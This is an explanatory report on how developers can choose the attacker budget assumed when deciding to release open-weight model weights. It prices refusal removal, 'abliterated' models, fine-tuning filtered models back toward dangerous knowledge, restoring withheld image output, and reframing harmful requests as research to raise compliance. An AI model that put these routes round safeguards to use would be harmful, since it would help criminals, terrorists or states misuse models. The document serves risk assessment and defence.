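# Choosing the Attacker Budget Assumed in Open-Weight Release Decisions

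## Why releasing model weights requires an assumed attacker

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the output improves. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama models. Developers of closed models keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model.

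A developer that publishes a model's weights often wants to keep the model from helping with dangerous tasks, for example by training it to refuse requests for help with weapons or by leaving a hazardous subject out of the training data. Once the weights are public, other people can try to undo these safeguards on their own machines, so the decision to publish depends on an estimate of how hard that would be.

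The estimate matters because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of guidelines from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate it with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A host can take a file down, but existing copies keep working and users can pass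 them on over peer-to-peer networks, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

Most of the protection around a closed model is also outside its weights, so releasing the weights leaves it behind. On a hosted service, separate programs screen requests and replies, staff look for patterns of abuse, and the company can close an account. A developer can ship a filter with the model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable. The developer also does not normally see what anyone asks a downloaded model. The only safeguards in the released weights are those put there by training, and an attacker can train the weights too.

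### How an attacker changes a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of data or tasks. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning, in which the attacker collects example prompts with the desired answers and adjusts the weights until the model produces similar answers. A few dozen examples can change one of a model's habits, but teaching it a subject takes far more, and someone has to find or write them.

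Reinforcement learning can train a model without example answers. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This suits work where success is easier to check than to demonstrate, such as breaking into a practice computer system. The attacker needs computing time to generate the attempts and skill to build tasks and graders that work.

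Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the resources needed for both kinds of training. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction, so the model runs on W + γBA, where B and A are thin matrices and γ is a scaling constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank-16 correction holds about 131,000 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. *LoRA* (2021) reports cutting the number of trainable parameters in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

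For most purposes, low-rank adaptation saves hardware without worsening the results. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. The company attributes the reinforcement learning result to how little information that kind of training delivers. Ten thousand mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit per attempt, provide 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 correction to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters to store them in. Low-rank adaptation does fall behind on very large datasets, which resemble those used in original training. An attacker who only wants to change how a model behaves can therefore use hardware not much bigger than what is needed to run it, but one who wants to add a great deal of new material may have to pay for full fine-tuning.

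### Four things a developer can hold back

What the attacker has to pay depends heavily on what is missing.

Willingness to answer is the cheapest thing for an attacker to restore, because a model that refuses a request usually still has the ability to answer it. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, says that removing the safety tuning from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B cost under $200 and left its performance intact. OpenAI's researchers did the same to their own model, gpt-oss, before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) rewarded it for complying with unsafe prompts, which brought refusals close to 0% while its score on a hard science test held up. People outside laboratories also remove refusals. In a conference talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted some 7,000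 models on Hugging Face labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". "Abliterated" means that refusals were edited out of the weights without ordinary training.

Attackers have more difficulty teaching a model dangerous knowledge it never had than removing safeguards added after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. The strictest filter dropped every document containing two or more terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training set. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. The models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), whereas safeguards added after training had generally failed within several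 hundred steps.

To train missing knowledge back into a filtered model, an attacker needs a collection of relevant text and perhaps someone able to judge it. Casper and colleagues remark that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, which leaves the data as the main expense, and nobody has established how hard the data are to get. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so for some purposes an attacker can use a search tool or a textbook instead of training the model. Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues saw no clear effect on its biology scores.

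A developer may also withhold a component or a modality (a type of input or output, such as images or speech). The French laboratory Kyutai (2025) published a speech model that can base its voice on a ten-second sample, but withheld the voice-cloning capability "to prevent abuse" and offered a set of ready-made voices. Meta trained its Chameleon models on text and images together, but released them with text output only and said it was not releasing the image generation model.

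Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) soon restored Chameleon's missing image output in *ANOLE*. They reasoned that a model trained on both text and images should already be able to produce images. They froze nearly all of the network and trained only the part of the final layer that scores image tokens, fewer than 40 million parameters. Training used 5,859 images and took about half an hour on eight A100 GPUs, or four GPU-hours. They report selected sample images but no benchmark scores, so we can't tell whether they recovered everything Meta had held back. Still, their result shows that a missing output may be a poor guide to how much work is needed to restore it. If image generation had depended on a separate network that Meta kept, an outsider would have had to build a replacement and fit it to the rest of the model, which is a different and probably larger job.

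General capability is the most expensive of the four for an attacker to obtain. If a developer releases a weaker model and keeps its strongest one, the released weights contain no hidden capability that a short fine-tuning run could bring out. The attacker would have to repeat much of the developer's work, with comparable data, hardware and staff. Wallace and colleagues assume that even their well-funded adversary cannot train a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch. Waiting may be cheaper, because open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). An ability that is out of reach today may later be free to download from another developer.

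### The release rule

Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any known safeguard in a model's weights, and that the practical aim is to make this sufficiently onerous. How onerous it must be depends on the attacker, because a sum that stops a student may be trivial for a government ministry. A release decision therefore needs to assume an attacker with a specified budget.

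The developer releases the weights if the restoration cost, C, is greater than the attacker budget, B. C is the least anyone must spend to bring the released model up to K, a level of a withheld capability that the developer does not want outsiders to reach. B is the money, computing time, data, staff and time the developer assumes an attacker can spend, expressed here as a single sum.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) uses a version of the same idea, but measures the attacker's budget in training steps instead of dollars. The defender picks a measure of harmfulness and sets a threshold on it. A model has strong resistance if no amount of training takes it past the threshold, and weak resistance if doing so takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. If Casper and colleagues are right, strong resistance is unattainable, and every real release relies on weak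 resistance.

A developer can apply the rule in two ways. It can fix B, spend that much attacking its own model, and release the model if the capability reached stays below K. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, assuming an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. Or it can fix K and measure the cost of reaching it, as in the $200 figure for Llama 2. With perfect measurement the two methods must agree, because the cheapest route to K costs more than B exactly when no attack costing B or less reaches K. But a fixed-budget test gives a result for only one assumed attacker, whereas readers can compare a measured cost with whatever budget they think an attacker would have.

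Suppose a developer is about to publish a model. It sets K at 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the score at which its biologists think a model would start to give a novice real help. Its testers then attack the model with increasingly large budgets. The figures are invented.

| Total spent | What the money pays for | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Prompts to the released model, which mostly refuses | 15% |
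| $200 | Refusal removal | 35% |
| $10,000 | Fine-tuning on public biology texts | 45% |
| $250,000 | Specialists to write new exercises, and reinforcement learning on them | 60% |
| $1 million | More exercises and longer training | 70% |

With B = $10,000, the best attack scores 45% and the developer publishes. With B = $1 million, it scores 70% and the developer does not. Fixing K gives the same two decisions, because C is $250,000, which is between the two budgets. The weights are identical in both cases. A pass at the lower budget is also weak evidence about the higher one. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the defender commits to a safeguard before release, and the attacker, who then has the weights, decides afterward how long to keep training.

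The $250,000 in the table is the cost of the cheapest attack the testers found. Testers can only try the attacks they think of, so a cleverer attacker may find a cheaper one. A successful attack proves that C is no higher than what that attack cost. A failed attack proves much less, but developers rely on failed attacks when they publish weights.

The estimate of C therefore depends heavily on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to bring out the most a model can do by removing refusals, giving it tools, allowing repeated attempts or training it for the task. Poor elicitation makes C look higher than it is. On one set of long-form biology questions in the OpenAI tests, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it beat the human experts' baseline.

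A score is also only a stand-in for harm. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. OpenAI sets its threshold for "High" biological capability at "meaningful counterfactual uplift" to novices trying to create known biological threats. The same model may give a beginner a lot of uplift and a trained virologist almost none, so K too depends on who the attacker is.

A similar comparison for the release as a whole gives its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and tools. Kapoor and colleagues, who proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk, include closed models and ordinary web search in the baseline. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to biological weapons, and found that past studies had mostly failed to make the comparison clearly. Considering marginal risk can give a developer reason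 to depart from the simple rule. If an attacker with budget B can already reach K with some other model, a restoration cost below B is a weaker reason to withhold this one.

The analysis so far takes B as given, but the developer has to decide whose budget it is. A company can try to turn some customers away from a hosted service, but anyone can download released weights. Tse and colleagues list the possible users, from ordinary people who never work with the weights directly to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's own, and note that an open release cannot admit some and exclude others. The developer in the example can defend either verdict, depending on whether it sets B to the budget of a hobbyist, a criminal group or a state program.

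## What hobbyists, criminal groups and state programs can spend

After a group of researchers described their work on models that resist retraining for harmful purposes on an AI safety forum, a commenter asked, "What attack budget are you imagining defending against?" In one paper, the group had tested its defence against a single pass over 10,000 training examples, which the commenter considered a tiny attack compared with the training that produced the model. If the worry was that the open-source community would remove a model's safety training, the commenter suggested assuming a budget of at least $1 million, and maybe much more. For China or a large terrorist group, the commenter suggested 1% to 10% of the cost of training a model from scratch, and saw no promising way to stop attackers with that much money.

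Domenic Rosati of Dalhousie University, who posts as domenicrosati and worked on *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, replied that the point was critical. Rosati admitted to having no particular attacker in mind and agreed that the paper had used "baby" sized attacks. Rosati conceded that such defences would not affect groups that can train their own model from scratch, but thought stopping everyone else was still worthwhile. Rosati also imagined a future in which governments can trace very large training runs. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would then have to alter an existing model, and a defence that made this almost as expensive as building a new one would be valuable.

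The commenter gave no evidence for either figure, and the percentage rule oddly ties the budget to the model instead of the attacker. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND. The rule would therefore give China about $0.8 million to $7.8 million to spend on altering GPT-4, and about $2 million to $20 million for Gemini Ultra. For a model that cost $5 million to train, it would give China at most $500,000, half of what the same commenter allowed the open-source community. The rule makes some sense as a limit on what an attacker would rationally pay, since nobody needs to alter a model if building an equal one costs less, but it doesn't account for how much money an attacker has.

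### Five levels of attacker

The RAND report sorts hacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity", a single scale that combines the attacker's money, staff, expertise, infrastructure and existing access. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting research secrets, uses the same definitions.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
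|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hacker | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hacker | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Major criminal hacking group or well-resourced terrorist organisation | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group or intelligence agency | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
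| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Each budget is the maximum for a single operation. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year at the fourth level, but they keep the fifth for a handful of top priorities. RAND's hobbyist has $1,000, a thousandth of what the forum commenter proposed for the open-source community. Most of the gap is because RAND's figure is for one person working for a few days, while the commenter's is for a whole community.

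RAND wrote the levels to work out how well a company must guard its weights against theft. It left published models out of the study because guarding particular copies is pointless once anyone can download the model. Much of what the levels measure also stops mattering once the weights are public. A thief has to spend money on finding software flaws, bribing employees or getting into buildings, while someone who downloads open weights can spend the whole budget on changing the model. RAND also puts disgruntled employees at the third level because of their access, despite their small budgets. That access is much less useful when the weights are open, unless the employee can take something the developer withheld.

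The staff would also need different skills. The people in RAND's larger teams specialise in cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations, and ten of them might be worse at fine-tuning than one graduate student in machine learning. Attackers with a downloaded model would also be under less pressure than intruders, who may not get another chance if they trip an alarm. They can fail in private as often as their budget allows.

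According to RAND, someone who has stolen a model needs only two more things to misuse it: computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and knowledge of its architecture, which developers of open-weight models publish anyway. This is a fair account of the attacker's needs when the model has a dangerous ability and merely refuses to use it. If the developer filtered the knowledge out of the training data, the attacker will spend most of their money after downloading the model.

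A tester who borrows RAND's budgets also has to decide whether they include wages. Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would leave little for computing time if it had to cover their pay. For states, a budget can instead understate what they can do. RAND warns against judging them by the full cost of an attack, because they reuse tools and infrastructure they have already paid for. A fine-tuning run would likewise cost a ministry much less than the market price if it already owned a computing cluster and employed machine-learning engineers.

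### Aum Shinrikyo

RAND's ceiling of $1 million is too low for at least one terrorist group. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had a net worth of about $1.5 billion that month, by one cult leader's estimate. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts the cult's worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000, the range preferred by most of the officials and specialists the subcommittee interviewed. It also describes the cult's recruitment as highly technical.

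Figures for what Aum spent on weapons are patchy. Crime Library's *False Prophet* puts the cost of its sarin factory at $10 million, but this is a popular account, so the number is only a rough guide. One of its leaders reportedly made eight trips to Russia in 1994 with a budget of $15 million, looking for a nuclear bomb, but did not get one. If these figures are roughly right, Aum spent ten times RAND's ceiling for terrorists on the sarin factory alone, and could have paid 10% of GPT-4's training cost.

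Aum was patient too. It had a laboratory for making toxins by 1990, and over the next five years it repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in Tokyo, with no recorded injuries. Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failure did not dissuade the cult. Few release tests could imitate an attacker who keeps trying through five years of failure.

The cult's chemical weapons worked much better, killing at least 19 people in two attacks. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of the cult, and his team interviewed key members, some of them on death row, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Danzig traced the difference to the kind of knowledge each weapon requires. In remarks reported in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training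 can make a chemical agent by following a recipe.

Aum could not buy the skill it lacked. It had little success recruiting biologists and failed to hire Russian chemical-weapons engineers. Its lead biologist had a doctorate in virology, but one hypothesis is that he did not appreciate the difference between botulinum toxin and the bacterium that makes it. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) uses this as an example of a gap that a chatbot might fill. Aum's failure had other causes too, and a chatbot's advice would not have given anyone the hands-on feel that Danzig describes. Still, a group like Aum, with plenty of money but short of knowledge, is a reason to worry about a restored biology model.

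Aum is also very unusual. Besides Aum's, Bleek counts only one known non-state attempt to make and spread aerosolised biological weapons or anthrax, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. A developer that bases its assumed attacker budget on Aum is planning for something close to the worst terrorist group on record. That may be the right choice for a harm that could kill thousands of people.

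### Ransomware groups

Ransomware groups lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $892 million in payments to them in 2024 and about $820 million in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. FinCEN, the US agency for financial crime, used reports filed under bank secrecy law to count $1.1 billion in 2023 and $734 million in 2024. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) notes that FinCEN's figures cover only reported crime and are presumably too low.

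These totals cover the whole industry, and one gang takes in far less. Police operations have broken several large gangs into smaller independent ones. The median payment in 2025 was $59,565, so a gang would need about 17 such payments to raise $1 million before costs. RAND's third level therefore looks reasonable for a well-established criminal group but high for a typical one.

Even a gang with $1 million might not spend it on altering a model, because it has cheaper ways to make money. Some hackers, called initial access brokers, break into companies and sell the access to other criminals. The Record cites an average price of $439 per victim in 2026, down from about $1,400 in 2023. If restoring a model's hacking ability cost $250,000, a gang could buy access to more than 500 companies for the same money. Much of this cheap access is of limited use, so the comparison makes buying it look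 better than it is, but it gives a rough sense of the alternative to altering a model.

A gang might spend more on altering a model if it could sell the result. Ransomware developers already rent their software to other criminals by subscription, which brings in money whether or not any victim pays. A gang that did the same with an altered model could recover its costs from many customers, so the relevant budget would depend more on the size of the market for the model than on the gang's savings.

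### State programs

States can outspend everyone else. In the United States, the Chemical Warfare Service's budget grew from $2 million in 1940 to over $1 billion in 1942, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. That budget covered the whole service, which didn't set up a formal biological weapons program until 1943. The program's research centre at Camp Detrick employed some 4,000 people. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat organisation also had thousands of personnel, according to *Nuclear blindness*. Both programs employed more people than the 1,000-person operation at the top of RAND's scale.

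The cost of modern hacking programs is harder to estimate, but some bring in a great deal of money. Chainalysis estimates that North Korea's hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, roughly 59% of the total stolen that year (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*). That would pay for about 200 operations at RAND's fourth-level ceiling. However, the figure measures income rather than spending on hacking, and the regime has other uses for the money.

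Staff and time are not much of a constraint either. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes cyber-espionage organisations with more than 1,000 personnel that can run an operation for years. This description is close to RAND's fifth level, and the article draws on RAND's lead author, so it adds little independent support.

The estimates for states are the least certain. The experts RAND consulted agreed much more about what the three lower levels could do than about the top two, and many national security specialists told RAND that most advanced state attacks never become public. A developer that assumes a state attacker can use the same scale to justify a budget of $10 million or $1 billion, depending on how much it thinks the state wants the capability.

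### Wealth, skill and willingness

A group's wealth is a poor estimate of its attacker budget. The release rule depends on how much the group would spend on altering a model, given its other uses for the money. Aum had $1.5 billion and put perhaps $10 million into a sarin factory, but an accident had shut the factory down by the time of the Tokyo attack. A state with billions may see no point in altering someone else's model if it can train its own.

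Restoration cost assumes an attacker who knows what to do. A rich group without machine-learning engineers will pay more than that or fail, and Aum's experience with biologists suggests that an illegal group can't always hire the people it needs. A group may also assign the experts it has to other work. Aum assembled and sold computers, and one of its leaders had specialised in artificial intelligence at Japan's space program, but the cult put him in charge of its operations in Russia.

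Hobbyists, by contrast, have little money, but some of them know a lot about machine learning and enjoy the work. If removing a safeguard takes 200 hours of skilled labour at $100 an hour, a company would pay $20,000 for that labour, while a volunteer would pay only for computing time. The thousands of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face suggest that plenty of people will do this work for free. A cash budget of $1,000 can therefore understate what a hobbyist could do, just as $10 million would have overstated what Aum could do in biology.

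### Terrorists and cheap tools

Aum was unusual among terrorist groups. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argued in 2026 that terrorists have historically favoured technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use and easy to adapt. They expected generative AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do, and thought many of the predicted threats were still hypothetical. On this view, a developer has little reason to fear that a terrorist group will pay for an elaborate fine-tuning project.

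Adam Hadley, who runs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of this reasoning in CTC Sentinel (2026) but draws the opposite conclusion. Hadley argues that if terrorists prefer simple tools, open models with their refusals removed should be more worrying, because they are now simple tools. Anyone can download one and use it on private hardware without an account. They are also cheap to make. Hadley cites work that cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1% for less than $200, the same price that NTIA gives for a much smaller Llama 2 model.

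Hadley's organisation tested 27 models with nearly 2,500 harmful requests. Two were community-made versions with the safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The other 25 were not reliably safe either. Across all the models, about a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Changing the stated reason for a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The attacker budget can therefore be zero for some of the help that terrorists want, because rewording the request is enough.

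The evidence that terrorists have taken up stripped models is weaker. CTC Sentinel reports more than 30 plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used an altered open model or whether they would have failed without AI. Hadley also acknowledges that removing refusals can damage a model's performance, and that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too big for an individual to run at home. He expects size to stop being a barrier once someone offers a stripped version as an online service.

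Both sides of this argument can be right, because they apply to different safeguards. An ordinary terrorist who prefers cheap tools is unlikely to spend $1 million teaching a model the biology it lacks. But refusals are very weak protection against the same person, who can let somebody else remove them. A developer that relies on refusals alone therefore has to worry about misuse by almost anyone, whatever it believes about well-funded groups.

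### Matching the attacker to the harm

Frontier developers and the British and US government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. Which attacker is the main worry depends on the type of attack.

For known biological agents, the concern is mainly about novices, who gain the most from a model and greatly outnumber experts. But a biology test needs more than a novice's budget, because the person who uses the restored model doesn't have to be the person who restores it. A group like Aum could pay a few engineers to alter a model and then give it to members with no training in biology. The test's budget therefore depends on what such a group could spend, even though the capability that counts as dangerous depends on what a novice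 could do with the model.

Cyberattacks give more reason to assume a skilled group from the start. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released later that month. CTC Sentinel reports that the model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. A beginner whose model stops at step 17 may not know how to continue, but a ransomware gang has people who can take over, and it gains from having the first half done automatically.

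Some criminal groups may be able to improve the model by reinforcement learning as well as remove its refusals, so a cyber test that only removes refusals would leave out the attackers with the most to gain. To match the third level on RAND's scale, the test would need about ten skilled people, several months and up to $1 million.

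## What a sum of money buys in computing time, data and staff

To test a model against a $1 million attacker, a developer has to work out how much computing time, training data and staff the money would buy. Computing time is the easiest to price because anyone can rent GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, by the hour. A short calculation then converts the rental bill into a number of training tokens.

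### From dollars to tokens

Take Inkling, an open-weight model with 41 billion active parameters that Thinking Machines released in July 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, at $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at most, but training jobs lose time moving data around. The calculation here assumes 40% of the maximum, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which a beginner might not reach. With $1 million:

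1. $1,000,000 ÷ $2.95 an hour = 339,000 GPU-hours.
2. 339,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 = 4.9 × 10^23 operations.
3. 4.9 × 10^23 ÷ (6 × 41 billion) = 2.0 trillion tokens.

At a price of $2.50 an hour, the same sum would buy 2.3 trillion.

The 6 in the last step is a standard approximation, which *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses to price attacks on language models. Running a token forward through a model takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to find how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Low-rank adaptation skips part of the backward pass, so the same budget would cover perhaps 3 trillion tokens.

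Only the parameters a token uses, called active parameters, count toward the number of operations. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters sit in blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Each token uses 41 billion of the model's 975 billion parameters.

Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The last column compares each budget with that figure.

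| Budget | GPU-hours | Operations | Training tokens | Share of Inkling's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 68 | 9.8 × 10^19 | 400 million | 0.0009% |
| $10,000 | 3,400 | 4.9 × 10^21 | 20 billion | 0.04% |
| $1 million | 339,000 | 4.9 × 10^23 | 2.0 trillion | 4.4% |
| $10 million | 3.4 million | 4.9 × 10^24 | 20 trillion | 44% |

Because an attacker chooses the training material, even the small shares in the last column for the lower budgets can have a large effect. Four hundred million tokens is roughly 3,000 long books, and more than the 300 million tokens of fine-tuning that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* substantially resisted. Two trillion tokens is about 15 million books, which is more than anyone has on a narrow subject such as growing dangerous viruses. An attacker with $1 million who wants to teach a model such a subject will run out of good text long before running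 out of computing time.

A budget of $10 million approaches the cost of training a new model. At the same prices, training Inkling on 45 trillion tokens would cost about $23 million. Thinking Machines used newer chips and also paid for experiments and later training, so this isn't an estimate of what it spent. But we can use the figure to apply the forum commenter's rule of 1% to 10% of training cost, which for Inkling would be $230,000 to $2.3 million.

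### The price of a GPU-hour

The token counts depend heavily on where the attacker rents GPUs. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated the same month, lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98. $1 million buys 3.9 trillion tokens at the lowest of these prices and 0.8 trillion at the highest. The cheapest GPUs may lack the fast connections needed to train a large model across many chips.

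Prices also change over time. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, so $1 million bought more than twice as many hours by the end of that period. But SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. It also reports that GPUs available without a contract had sold out, so an attacker with cash might not have found any to rent that spring. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus.

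Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rental prices rose during 2026 while token prices for hosted models fell sharply. A dollar therefore bought less training at the end of the year than at the start, but more generated text, so a budget in dollars needs to state the date it applies to.

### Memory

The $200 row in the table is too optimistic for a model as large as Inkling. The amount of computation depends on the 41 billion active parameters, but all 975 billion have to be in memory because the next token may need any of the experts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists a requirement of 2 terabytes of GPU memory, which means eight B300 GPUs or sixteen H200s. At EconoTimes' late November prices, the B300s cost $87 an hour and the H200s $110, so the hobbyist's $200 lasts about two hours, including the time spent downloading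 the file and getting the software to work. A compressed version needs 600 gigabytes and runs on four B300s for about $43 an hour.

Training a model takes more memory than running it. Full fine-tuning with Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores several extra numbers for every parameter and typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter. For Inkling that is nearly 16 terabytes, the memory of about 200 H100s. Low-rank adaptation avoids most of this memory use. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes other savings, such as moving part of the model to cheaper ordinary memory. It cites one method that combined low-rank adaptation with lower-precision weights and cut fine-tuning memory by a factor of 15.

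An attacker can also pay someone else to hold the model in memory. Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, charges by the token, so a customer can train Inkling without renting a cluster. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models but is cheap for short experiments and for large mixture-of-experts models. But the attacker's training data pass through the company's servers, and the company can refuse a customer.

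Hobbyists could share the cost instead. Chan and colleagues describe methods for training one model across many people's computers over slow connections, and for combining models that different people have fine-tuned separately. These methods may raise the total cost while lowering what each person pays. A thousand hobbyists with $1,000 each could raise $1 million, but it is unclear whether that many strangers could organise such a project in secret.

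### Reinforcement learning

The formula works reasonably well for supervised fine-tuning, where the attacker already has the training text, but it can be badly wrong for reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate that text first.

Market prices are a better guide to the cost of generating text than a count of operations. Generation needs only the forward pass, a third of the work of training, but the model writes one token at a time, and for each one the GPU has to fetch the weights it needs from memory. Much of the chip's arithmetic capacity then sits idle, so the assumption of 40% no longer holds. LLM Reference lists text generated by Inkling at $4.05 per million tokens from Baseten and $4.68 from Tinker, while by the formula, training costs about 50 cents per million. Retail prices include the provider's profit, so an attacker who rents GPUs and keeps them busy might pay less.

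Suppose an attacker uses 10,000 problems, with 32 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 6.4 billion tokens. Training on them costs about $3,200 by the formula. Generating them at Baseten's price costs another $26,000, so the whole run costs about nine times the formula's estimate.

Longer attempts cost more per token as well as in total. According to modelcompare.dev (2026), Tinker charges twice as much per token for Inkling when the model can take in about 260,000 tokens at once as when the limit is about 66,000. This matters for hacking because a single attempt can involve hundreds of commands and their output.

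The attacker also has to build the tasks and the graders. Thinking Machines ran more than 30 million attempts when it trained Inkling, in a mix of human-made and synthetic environments. One of its graders checked factual claims by searching the web, so grading used computing time too. A program can often check whether a practice break-in worked, but exercises in laboratory biology need somebody who knows the answers. If an expert paid $100 an hour spends five hours on each exercise and its marking scheme, 1,000 exercises cost $500,000.

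The returns on all this spending diminish. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for reinforcement learning raised Inkling's scores on reasoning tests by roughly the same amount. If that pattern held for a dangerous capability, increasing the budget from $1 million to $10 million would add about as much capability as increasing it from $100,000 to $1 million. The pattern might not hold, particularly if the attacker runs out of good training exercises.

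### Data, failed runs and pay

Even in supervised fine-tuning, computing can be a trivial part of the cost. Training on 10,000 example answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total, costs about $5 by the formula. If a specialist paid $100 an hour needs half an hour to write each answer, the answers cost $500,000.

Synthetic data can reduce this cost. In 2023 Chan and colleagues thought it plausible that model-written text would eventually make specialised datasets much cheaper, but they described a dispute over whether training on it improved a model's knowledge or only made its answers look better. Thinking Machines has since used text from other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, to start Inkling's post-training. Synthetic data helps an attacker only if an available model has already learned the withheld subject. Otherwise the attacker still needs an expert, at least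 to discard wrong answers.

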